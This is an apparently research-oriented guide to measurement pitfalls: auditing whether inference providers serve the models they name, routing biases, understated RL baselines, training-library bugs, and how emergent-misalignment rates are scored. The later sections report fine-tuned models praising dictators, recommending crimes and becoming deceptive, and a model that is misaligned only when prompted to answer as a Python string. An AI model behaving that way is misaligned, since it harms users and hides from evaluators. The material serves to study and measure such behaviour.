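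If a developer trains a model this way and releases the low-bit weights, those weights are the reference. The same is true of any checkpoint the developer publishes at low precision, such as DeepSeek's 8-bit files. A provider that lists such a model as 8-bit may be serving exactly what the developer released, and converting the files to 16 bits can't restore detail they never contained. Checking whether a provider has rounded the weights further takes a separate test. The provider may also have quantized the KV cache, which the label on the weights doesn't cover.

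## Testing whether a provider serves the model it names

*DiFR* includes an audit of five companies that were selling access to Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. The researchers sent each endpoint the same 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, asked for up to 500 tokens per answer, and collected about 500,000 tokens from each. They ran the model themselves in vLLM, once at 16 bits and once each with 8-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache and 4-bit weights. They then scored each endpoint's text by how far its tokens departed from those their 16-bit copy would have generated, and used the local runs as reference points for interpreting the scores.

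| Provider | Where its score fell | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | Between the 16-bit run and the 8-bit cache | Fits the near-16-bit service it advertised |
| Silicon Flow | Near the 8-bit weights | Fits the 8-bit service it advertised |
| Hyperbolic | Further from the 16-bit run | Unknown |
| Cerebras | Further from the 16-bit run | Older chat template and system prompt |
| DeepInfra | Further from the 16-bit run | Older chat template and system prompt |

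The old template matters because the researchers' copy scored each answer with its own version of the prompt. A model given a different system prompt would produce some different words, and the test would count those as departures even if the weights were identical. The researchers think the template probably explains much of the gap for Cerebras and DeepInfra, but they didn't separate it from other causes. Scoring the same answers again with the old template would do that. If the new scores were close to those of the 16-bit run, the weights would be fine.

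### Why identical requests give different answers

A correctly run model can give different answers to the same greedy request, so comparing an endpoint's text word for word with the reference copy's would be simpler but could wrongly flag an endpoint that serves the right model.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

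Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, and it affects how the kernels split up their sums. The same batch gives the same result every time, but users can't see or control what else is in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for SGLang and adds the reuse of cached prompts as another cause.

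To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may change as a result.

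All 1,000 answers were identical when the kernels added numbers in the same order at every batch size. A test on Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds with these kernels, instead of the usual 26. They are useful on a researcher's own server, but they can't make two companies' outputs match, because a different GPU or software version can also change the rounding.

### Scoring an endpoint's text with a reference copy

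An auditor can avoid this problem by replaying the endpoint's answer in the reference copy and scoring every token. The reference copy scores each token given the endpoint's preceding text, so an early difference counts once and doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. Replaying is also faster than generating, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel.

The simplest score is cross-entropy, which measures how surprising the text is to the reference copy. If that copy gives token t<sub>i</sub> the probability p(t<sub>i</sub>), the cross-entropy of an n-token answer is

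H = −(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> ln p(t<sub>i</sub>)

Three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 1% have a cross-entropy of 1.80. If the last probability were 50%, it would be 0.50.

In *DiFR*'s tests at a temperature of 1, text from the 16-bit Llama model had an average cross-entropy of about 0.51, and text from its 4-bit copy averaged 0.56. Individual tokens' values had a standard deviation of more than 0.9, so it takes thousands of tokens to detect this gap reliably. The gap is also easy to hide. When the researchers lowered the 4-bit copy's temperature until its average matched the original's, cross-entropy detected the quantization barely better than chance.

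Token-DiFR, the method the researchers recommend, also uses the randomness in sampling. Many engines, including vLLM, choose a token by adding a random number to each score and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can reproduce them. If z<sub>i</sub> is the reference copy's score for token i, g<sub>i</sub> its random number, T the temperature and t the token that the endpoint returned, the margin is

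δ = max<sub>i</sub>(z<sub>i</sub> + T·g<sub>i</sub>) − (z<sub>t</sub> + T·g<sub>t</sub>)

The margin is zero if the endpoint returned the token the reference copy would have produced. Here is an example with three possible tokens and a temperature of 1.

| Token returned | Score | Random number | Total | Margin | Margin at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5.0 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
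| Lyon | 4.2 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Nice | 2.0 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

The reference copy would choose Lyon. If the endpoint returned Paris, its margin would be 0.3, which rounding might explain. Rounding is much less likely to explain Nice. The auditor caps very large margins and averages over many tokens. An answer whose three tokens had margins of 0, 0.3 and 0 would score 0.1. At temperature zero the random numbers drop out of the formula, so the auditor doesn't need the seed. This let the researchers audit the five companies without their cooperation.

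The next table compares several altered copies of Llama 3.1 8B with the reference copy. All of them used a temperature of 1 and the same seed as the reference, except where noted.

| Copy | Tokens that matched | Margin exceeded by 1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings on another type of GPU | 99% | 0.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 | 97% | 0.09 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 97% | 0.24 |
| 8-bit weights | 97% | 0.24 |
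| 4-bit weights | 92% | 1.04 |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 5.58 |

Even the 4-bit copy chose the same token 92% of the time, so a short sample can easily look normal. Token-DiFR needed about 300 tokens to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly, and typically 1,000 to 5,000 to detect an 8-bit cache. Cross-entropy needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens for some faults, including quantization.

The result also depends on which copy of the model the auditor uses as a reference. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, Hugging Face's Transformers library matched the vLLM reference on 95% of tokens, while vLLM with an 8-bit cache matched on 96%. The unquantized Transformers run therefore differed from the reference at least as much as the quantized run did. The researchers left the Transformers run out of their main baseline for this model, and say that users must decide which differences to accept.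 An auditor should at least measure the gap between two trusted setups before accusing a provider.

Averages can also hide rare faults. In one simulation, Qwen3-30B-A3B's sampler ignored the scores for 1% of tokens and picked one of the top two at random. Averaging the margins failed to detect this when the baseline included several types of GPU, but counting only the most extreme margins detected it with 10,000 tokens. The cache fault in GLM-5 was much rarer, with four bad responses in 10,000. An audit with 2,000 prompts would find fewer than one on average, and probably none if the server wasn't busy.

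A greedy audit also reveals nothing about a fault in how an endpoint samples at other temperatures. A dishonest provider could serve the real model only at temperature zero. To audit ordinary sampling with Token-DiFR, the provider would have to accept a seed and disclose its sampling method. (Providers could also return compressed records of the model's activations, which revealed 4-bit weights within two tokens in the same tests, but this requires changes to their software.)

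### Comparing samples of text

Model equality testing needs only text from the endpoint and text from a trusted source, with no seed and no access to token probabilities. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe it as a test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. The steps are:

1. Collect several answers to each prompt from the endpoint, and the same number from the trusted source.
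2. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and count the positions where both have the same character.
3. Calculate the average similarity within each set and between the two sets.
4. Shuffle the answers between the sets many times, and see how often a random split produces a difference as large as the real one.

If S<sub>P</sub> and S<sub>Q</sub> are the average similarities within the two sets and S<sub>PQ</sub> is the average between them, the difference is

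D = S<sub>P</sub> + S<sub>Q</sub> − 2S<sub>PQ</sub>

If answers match at 40% of positions within each set and at 35% between the two sets, D is 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.10. D would be close to zero if both sets came from the same model.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization and watermarking. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

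Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and it flagged 11. At the 1% false-alarm rate they set, chance should account for fewer than one of these. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and Perplexity's answers were unusually alike. In three published continuations of the same text about a book of interviews, Perplexity's copy gave the same publisher and year each time, while the original weights gave different ones. All of Together's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that co-author Liang co-founded Together. The researchers didn't share the results with any provider before publication.

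Researchers should test with prompts from their own experiment, because the result can depend on the prompts. Fireworks' copy of Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia text but failed on programming problems and general instructions. A failure doesn't necessarily mean that the endpoint is worse. On the programming problems, the size of the difference was only moderately related to the gap in accuracy (R² = 0.39).

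Formatting can also distort the test's results. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in every trial because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer. The missing space shifts every later character by one position, so otherwise identical answers no longer line up. Once the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

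Their own method, the rank-based uniformity test, compares scores instead of characters. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the endpoint and 100 from a local reference copy. The auditor then uses the reference copy to rank each token in these answers among all possible tokens at that position, with rank 1 the most likely. An answer's score is the average natural logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so three tokens with ranks 1, 1 and 3 score about 0.37.

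The auditor then finds where the endpoint's answer falls among the m reference answers:

r = (L + U·E) / m

L is the number of reference answers with lower scores, E is the number with equal scores, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint runs the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the values of r for 100 prompts bunch near 1, the endpoint is producing less likely tokens than the reference does. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the values are from an even spread.

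This method sends ordinary user questions and never repeats one, so a provider would find it hard to recognise the audit. Zhu and colleagues also simulated providers that sent only some of their traffic to a quantized copy. Averaged over all shares of traffic, from none to all, their test detected 4-bit copies of three models 39% to 64% of the time, compared with 21% to 63% for model equality testing. Their test detected the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral 4.9% of the time, about the same as its 5% false-alarm rate.

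The test also flagged copies of Llama 3.2 3B on two live services, Nebius and Novita, in at least 96% of trials, compared with 9% for the same model on a different GPU. Novita also served the copy of DeepSeek R1 that wrote readable reasoning in the rerun, so a result for one of a provider's endpoints may not apply to another.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Endpoint output in the published tests | What it can miss |
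|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Text, and a reference copy that gives probabilities | Often thousands of tokens | Quantization hidden by a change in temperature |
| Token-DiFR | The same, with greedy text or a known seed | About 300 tokens for 4-bit weights, 1,000–5,000 for an 8-bit cache | Rare faults; at temperature zero, sampling faults |
| Model equality testing | Text from the endpoint and from a trusted source | 250 answers of 50 tokens, or 12,500 tokens | About a quarter of typical changes |
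| Rank-based uniformity test | Text, and a reference copy that gives probabilities | 100 answers of up to 30 tokens, or 3,000 tokens | Many 8-bit copies |

All of these tests used answers of about 500 tokens or fewer, so they could miss faults that begin later in a long answer and couldn't have found an output limit of several thousand tokens. They also don't check whether an endpoint handles tool calls properly. Moonshot AI and others publish verifiers for that.

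Passing a model equality test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this test to compare answers from unofficial services that claim to sell well-known proprietary models with answers from the official models. The test flagged one service's GPT-5 on both mathematics and science questions. The paper warns against treating a pass as proof that a service provides the model it names, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

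### Routers and pinning

Auditing one endpoint is of little use if the experiment's requests go to several. A router may choose providers by price or availability, and send requests elsewhere when one goes down. The provider can therefore change between a baseline run and a treatment run, even if the researcher's code stays the same.

Suppose a sound endpoint scores 60% on a test and a damaged one scores 40%. If a share s of the requests goes to the sound endpoint, the expected score is

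60s + 40(1 − s)

If baseline requests are split evenly between the sound and damaged endpoints, the baseline scores 50%. If the damaged endpoint then goes offline and every treatment request goes to the sound one, the treatment scores 60% and appears to add ten points, even though it had no effect.

A larger sample doesn't remove this bias, and can make the false result more convincing. A ten-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors with 100 answers per condition, which a careful researcher would attribute to chance, but about 4.5 standard errors with 1,000.

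The mix of providers serving a model can change greatly between runs. In saved logs connected with the dispute over R1's reasoning, the same configuration sent 90% of the requests for QwQ-32B to Nebius and 10% to DeepInfra in one run, but 15% to Nebius and 85% to DeepInfra in another. If one endpoint scored 20 points higher than the other, this change would shift the average score by 15 points.

Alternating between the two conditions with each request spreads most such changes evenly over both, but it doesn't help if the treatment affects routing. OpenRouter reorders providers by default for requests that include tools, so a comparison of a model with and without tools may also compare two sets of providers. Long prompts can have a similar effect if some providers can't accept them.

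The usual remedy is to pin the provider, which means naming one in each request and turning off fallback to others. A request then fails visibly when that provider is down. Researchers still have to choose a provider, and price is a poor guide. In July 2026, OpenRouter's most expensive endpoint for Llama 3.3 70B, a 16-bit model, served an 8-bit copy, while a cheaper endpoint offered the model at 16 bits.

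A public appeal that month urged AI safety researchers to pin their providers. Many of them did not know that OpenRouter could switch between copies of a model that differ in quality, although its documentation describes this. An OpenRouter employee responded to the appeal, which led to some corrections.

One critic agreed with the advice but objected that the first version relied on a language model's unchecked work. That version included a count of affected research codebases, among them a mathematics benchmark that the model had classed as safety research. The author later revised the text and said the numbers had only been spot-checked. The count isn't reliable evidence of how common the problem is, and a study's results may still be correct even if it called a router without pinning a provider.

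Pinning also can't stop a provider from changing its setup. Azure's copy of gpt-oss-120b ignored the requested reasoning effort until Microsoft repaired it in mid-August 2025. Its median score on the mathematics competition then rose from 80% to 93.3%. Researchers who pinned Azure throughout, but ran their baseline before the repair and their treatment afterwards, could have mistaken that 13-point rise for a treatment effect.

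### Measured gaps for gpt-oss

That competition was AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Willison gives the median of 32 runs for each provider, as published on two dates five days apart.

| Provider | 15 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
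| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |

Much of the variation disappeared within a week of publication, which suggests that publishing measurements gets faults fixed. The August 15 figures are therefore a poor guide to what these providers serve now. Endpoints with equal medians may still have differed, because the table doesn't show differences too small to change the median by one problem.

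ndurner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* cites results in which Amazon's copy also trailed the leading provider by 6.3 points on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and by 4.9 points on IFBench, a test of following instructions. Each GPQA Diamond question had 16 attempts, so the standard error of the 6.3-point gap should be only about one point. A different provider led on each test, so a single ranking wouldn't have identified the best one for every purpose.

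Self-hosted models can also give inconsistent results. ndurner found that gpt-oss-20b's scores on security tests sometimes differed by ten points or more between Transformers on a consumer graphics card and vLLM on a data-centre GPU. Both the hardware and the software differed, so either could be responsible.

### A public index of endpoints

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models and providers, launched an Endpoint Accuracy Index to track such differences. It runs the official weights on its own machines, following the developer's instructions, and publishes the commands it used. It then gives the same three tests to each commercial endpoint:

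- 500 tool-calling questions, with three attempts each
- 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test, with ten attempts each
- 25 questions about long documents, with ten attempts each

The index divides each of the endpoint's scores by the reference score and averages the three results. An endpoint reaches "parity" on a test if its result falls within the reference's 95% confidence interval.

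The first results covered three models. For GLM-5.2, some endpoints cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning, and the most restrictive ones scored half the reference or less on Humanity's Last Exam. For gpt-oss-120b, some endpoints scored 22% on tool calling, against 37% for the reference, and some produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same requested effort. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints matched the reference. The lowest-scoring endpoints for GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b wrote about half as many tokens as the reference, so comparing answer lengths can help reveal this kind of fault.

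The overall index can hide a serious fault on one test. For example, an endpoint that scored 22% on tool calling, which is 59% of the reference score, would still have an index of 86% if it matched the reference on the other two tests. Someone studying agents should therefore check the tool-calling result separately.

Parity is also easier to reach when the confidence interval is wide, a particular concern for a test with only 25 questions. Version 1.1, released in November 2026, narrowed the long-document intervals and added GLM-5.3 Flash and Muse Spark Open.

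All three tests measure capability, so an endpoint could match the original model on each and still refuse fewer harmful requests or write less readable reasoning, as some quantized copies do. The results apply to the date of measurement, and the index drops a model when a newer version in the same family replaces it. Researchers who keep using an older model for consistency may therefore have no current figures for it.

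## Fine-tuning studies: an understated baseline or a damaged trained model

Researchers who fine-tune an open-weight model (train its published weights further) usually test it before and after and attribute the difference to the training. This comparison is misleading if the first test understates what the original model could do, or if the training damages the model and the researchers mistake the damage for the effect they were studying.

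### Seven papers with low baselines

Several papers from 2025 reported that reinforcement learning (RL) improved a model's mathematical reasoning even when the rewards were random, wrong or based on the model's own confidence. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven popular RL papers. Most of them reported a much lower score for the model before RL than it had received from Qwen's developers or in a standardized test. In quite a few cases, the model scored lower after RL than the original model's standard score.

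*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a secondhand summary of the critique by Baobao Algorithm Notes, lists a suspected fault for each paper. Some of these are guesses, because the critics had only the settings each paper disclosed.

| What the training rewarded | Suspected fault in the baseline |
|---|---|
| Random, wrong or format-only signals | Score far below the model's standard one |
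| Confidence in the answer | Model didn't follow the answer format |
| The right answer to a single training problem | Very low temperature, and different test procedures before and after |
| Certainty about its own text | No worked examples in the prompt, and a poor answer format |
| A high probability for the reference answer | Temperature zero, against the developer's advice |
| Low entropy | Very low temperature |
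| Agreement among its own answers | Score below what others measured, probably because of different settings |

*Spurious Rewards*, the first paper in the table, used a baseline of about 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured 64.3% for the same model, so the size of the gain from training depends heavily on which baseline is used.

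| Reward | Reported gain | Approximate score after training | Lead over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 78% | 14 |
| Majority vote of the model's answers | 26.5 | 76% | 11 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 74% | 9 |
| One training problem | 24.4 | 73% | 9 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70% | 6 |
| Correct format only | 16.4 | 65% | 1 |

### Learning the format

The software that grades these tests has to find the final answer, and it often looks for one inside a box. A model that solves a problem but leaves out the box may get no credit. If solving and boxing are independent,

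score = share solved × share in a readable format

Suppose a model solves 65% of the problems but boxes its answer only 75% of the time, so it scores 49%. If training raises the boxing rate to 98% without teaching the model any mathematics, its score rises to 64%.

The format-only result in *Spurious Rewards* fits this explanation well. Training with a reward for correct format raised the model's score to about 65%, almost exactly the untrained model's standard score. But random and incorrect rewards raised it further, so format in this narrow sense can't be the whole explanation.

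*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with several reward signals and also tested the untrained model without a chat template. Training largely raised the model's score to what the untrained model already achieved with greedy decoding and no template. The template had lowered the untrained model's score, and training removed that disadvantage. Random rewards had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or even made it worse.

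The untrained model's high score may also be partly due to memorization. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 80% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered 58% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, but none from the newer AIME 2025. A Llama model answered 2.8% of the MATH-500 problems correctly. A gain on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that this Qwen model has learned to reason, whichever baseline one uses.

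Small details of the prompt and the grading code can also change the measured baseline. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that one earlier study omitted the usual instruction to box the answer, and that this can substantially shift a Qwen-Math model's baseline. According to *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), if the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter from A to E and Qwen's own grading code hasn't extracted such a letter, the code reads one from the text. A stricter harness could mark the same output wrong.

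Giving the untrained model a few worked examples is an easy way to teach it the format. Chandak and colleagues concede that it isn't fully fair to compare a model tested this way with a trained model that saw no examples. They argue that training which improves reasoning should at least beat a remedy that requires no training. That comparison is a reasonable test of whether the training is useful, but measuring the training's effect requires giving both models the same examples.

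### An objection to the critique

One reader objected that 49% was believable, because the original Qwen2.5-Math report gives the untrained model only 55.4% with four worked examples. The critics replied that Qwen's figure was for the full MATH test, whereas *Spurious Rewards* used the 500-problem subset. They also cited two other papers in which the model scored about 64% on the subset.

The reply supports the higher figure but doesn't fully explain the nine-point gap. If the 500 problems are a representative sample, the score on them should usually fall within four or five points of the full score, so the prompts or settings probably differed too.

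A better harness might add 15 points to the untrained model and nothing to the trained one, which has already learned the format. The 21-point gain from random rewards would then shrink to six. If the harness added 15 points to both, the gain would still be 21. Only a test of both models in the same harness can distinguish these cases. The critics agreed that this would be ideal but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained checkpoints hadn't been released.

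The reader suggested that the critique showed the papers had insufficient evidence for their conclusions, not that the conclusions were false, and the critics agreed.

### Testing both models in one harness

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on other RL-trained models. They used one harness and one type of GPU, gave each model its best decoding settings, and averaged ten runs on AIME and three on MATH-500.

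| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| The same after Open-RS3 training | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
| The same after DeepScaleR training | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| The same after Oat-Zero training | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 15.7% | 10.7% | 82.9% |

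Oat-Zero and two other RL methods raised the untuned Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 12 to 15 points, so the critique doesn't justify dismissing RL gains in general. These gains are only about half of the 28.8 points that *Spurious Rewards* reported for correct rewards, though the training methods differed. Oat-Zero's gain on AIME 2024 also disappeared on AIME 2025, which suggests that it had overfitted to older problems.

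The error can be in the trained model's score, as it was for Open-RS3. Its developers reported 46.7% on AIME 2024, but it scored 29.7% here and 30.9% in a standardized test by Tu and colleagues. Some other published scores were too low. One Nemotron model scored six points higher on a set of competition problems than its developers had reported. Tu and colleagues still consider RL effective on tasks where software can check the answer.

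Chance alone can produce large gains on a test as short as AIME. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing only the random seed moved scores by 5 to 15 points. If single runs have a standard deviation of five points, the difference between one run before training and one after has a standard error of about seven points. Averaging ten runs of each reduces it to about two. More runs don't remove the effect of using different computers, which shifted one model's AIME 2024 score by up to eight points.

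### Bugs that weakened the competing method

A baseline can also be too low because the baseline model was badly trained. Reasoning models often go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they learn to imitate worked solutions, and then RL. Several papers reported that "mixed-policy" methods, which blend the two stages, work better. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of this advantage to two bugs in the software used for the SFT baseline.

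The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. Training software can save memory by splitting a batch of examples into micro-batches, adding up the gradients (the weight adjustments computed from each micro-batch) and then updating the weights once. When the optimizer ran on the CPU, DeepSpeed passed on the gradients from only the first micro-batch. With eight micro-batches per update, the model would have learned from an eighth of its data, and no error message would have appeared.

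The other bug, in the OpenRLHF library, gave tokens in shorter mini-batches too much weight. The software averaged the loss, a measure of prediction error, within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages. If one mini-batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another has 900 tokens with an average of 1.0, the true average per token is 1.1. The software would calculate 1.5, because it counts each token in the short mini-batch nine times as much as one in the long mini-batch.

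| SFT baseline for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|
| With both bugs | 48.3% |
| Loss bug repaired | 49.1% |
| DeepSpeed bug repaired | 53.4% |
| Both repaired | 54.0% |
| Separate training library, verl | 53.8% |

The close match with verl is good evidence that the repairs were complete. The mixed-policy methods ran on verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the larger bug weakened only the baseline they were compared against.

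With a sound SFT stage, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0% on mathematics, compared with 53.2% for SRFT, the best published mixed-policy method. SRFT still led on tests outside mathematics, by 62.5% to 59.9%. SRFT's SFT baseline was understated because of poor settings rather than a bug. Its developers used a learning rate one-tenth of that in the other papers, and Limozin and colleagues found that the SRFT settings lowered the baseline by 5.5 points, about as much as the two bugs together.

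The gap was much larger on Llama 3.1 8B, at 43.7% to 21.5%, but the figures for the best rival method came from that method's own paper, which used a simpler chat template. Earlier papers had chosen that template because Llama reportedly couldn't follow the full prompt. Llama followed it without trouble after correct SFT, so the earlier failures were probably caused by faulty training rather than a limitation of the model.

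These results undermine the published comparisons, but mixed-policy training could still help a model that has already had proper SFT. None of the papers tested that combination.

### Emergent misalignment

Damage to the trained model is a particular concern in research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) says that such a model starts praising dictators and recommending crimes. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

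Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They excluded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that without the coherence filter, gibberish and refusals could count as harmful because they may also get low alignment scores.

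The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but 6% of the time on a preregistered set of 48. A misalignment rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which questions were asked.

Turner and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, which produced models that are easier to study. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes these as cleaner examples of the effect and reports that it appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured rates of 26.8% for a medical model, 34.5% for a financial one and 27.3% for a sports one, using 1,344 answers from each.

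Nadaf measured one of Turner and colleagues' published models at 24.0% and later at 27.9%. Nadaf's own fine-tuned models, based on Qwen2.5-14B, gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, and none of their 2,100 answers scored below 70 for coherence. The filter removed nothing, so incoherent text can't explain that result. (These rates aren't directly comparable with the 20% for GPT-4o, because the questions and judges differed.)

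### What excluding incoherent answers does to a rate

The filter matters much more when the training has damaged the model. Suppose 400 of a model's 1,000 answers are incoherent, and 60 of the other 600 are harmful. The harmful answers are 10% of the coherent answers and 6% of all answers.

Nobody knows what the 400 incoherent answers would have said if the model had stayed coherent. If a share x of them would have been harmful, the overall rate would have been

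6% + 40% × x

This gives 6% if none would have been harmful and 46% if all of them would. Each figure answers a different question.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How often does this model, as it stands, give a coherent harmful answer? | 6% |
| When it gives a coherent answer, how often is that answer harmful? | 10% |
| How often would it give a harmful answer if it were always coherent? | Between 6% and 46% |

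The 6% is the right figure for assessing the risk of using the damaged model as it is. People who want to know whether training changed the model's values are usually asking the last question, and they can use the 10% to answer it only if the incoherent answers would have been harmful as often as the coherent ones.

That assumption can easily fail. Suppose half the 1,000 answers are to questions about power and violence and half are to harmless ones. The model breaks down on 70% of the first group and 10% of the second, which leaves 150 and 450 coherent answers. If all 60 harmful answers are in the first group, 40% of that group's coherent answers are harmful. The model would have given about 200 harmful answers if it had always been coherent, or 20% of the total, compared with 10% of the coherent answers. Reporting results for each question would reveal this pattern, but it can't correct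 for harmful answers being more likely to break down than harmless answers to the same question.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences in *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field. Of the model's 1,200 answers, 918 were coherent, and 54 of those were misaligned. That is 5.9% of the coherent answers and 4.5% of the total. The share of the total could be at most 28%, if every incoherent answer were also misaligned. The training data was harmless, so a misalignment rate of a few percent after fine-tuning doesn't show that harmful data caused it.

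Heavy damage can make a model look safer. Nadaf altered an untrained model's activations to make it misaligned. At one strength, 98.1% of answers were coherent and 45.4% of all answers were misaligned. At the next higher strength, only 4.7% were coherent and the overall misalignment rate fell to 5.4%, although 87.4% of the coherent answers were misaligned. The overall rate can exceed the coherent share only if the two figures were averaged differently. Someone who saw only the overall rate could conclude that the stronger intervention had mostly removed the misalignment.

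### Separating damage from misalignment

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, along with coherence and general ability. Coherence fell on average in every model. They warn that where it fell a lot, the remaining answers may be a skewed sample. The table shows five of the eight models. A misalignment shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible result.

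| Model | Misalignment shift | Change in coherent answers, points | Change in ability, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Damage to the trained models doesn't explain the whole effect. Qwen3-8B lost the most coherence but shifted only moderately, and Gemma 4 31B became noticeably more deceptive with almost no loss of coherence. Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts paired with good answers, and these showed almost no shift. The result for Ministral is the least certain because the model also lost general ability, and a less capable model can give false answers without any change in its values.

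Qwen3.8-27B may have the opposite problem, since the training may have hardly changed it. The researchers trained only LoRA adapters, and in 48 of the model's 64 layers the adapters didn't reach the part that passes information between tokens. They suggest this may be why they saw no effect, so the result doesn't show that the model resists emergent misalignment.

Scoring adds its own errors. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges, and changed whether a score exactly on the threshold counted, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. In one set of 2,100 answers, Nadaf's judge used only ten different alignment scores, and more than four-fifths of the answers got either 20 or 30, so counting "30 or below" as misaligned instead of "below 30" would have changed the rate greatly.

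Nadaf also caught a fault that would have excluded every answer. A common method reads a judge's score from only its first output token. This judge wrote one digit per token, so the software would have read a coherence score of 85 as 8 and rejected the answer as incoherent. A researcher who saw only the final rate, without a count of excluded answers, could have reported that the model was perfectly safe.

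A model can also pass because the test questions don't resemble its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Its misalignment rate was below 0.4% on the usual questions, but rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string.

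## Studies of model internals: when the copy under study is not the model

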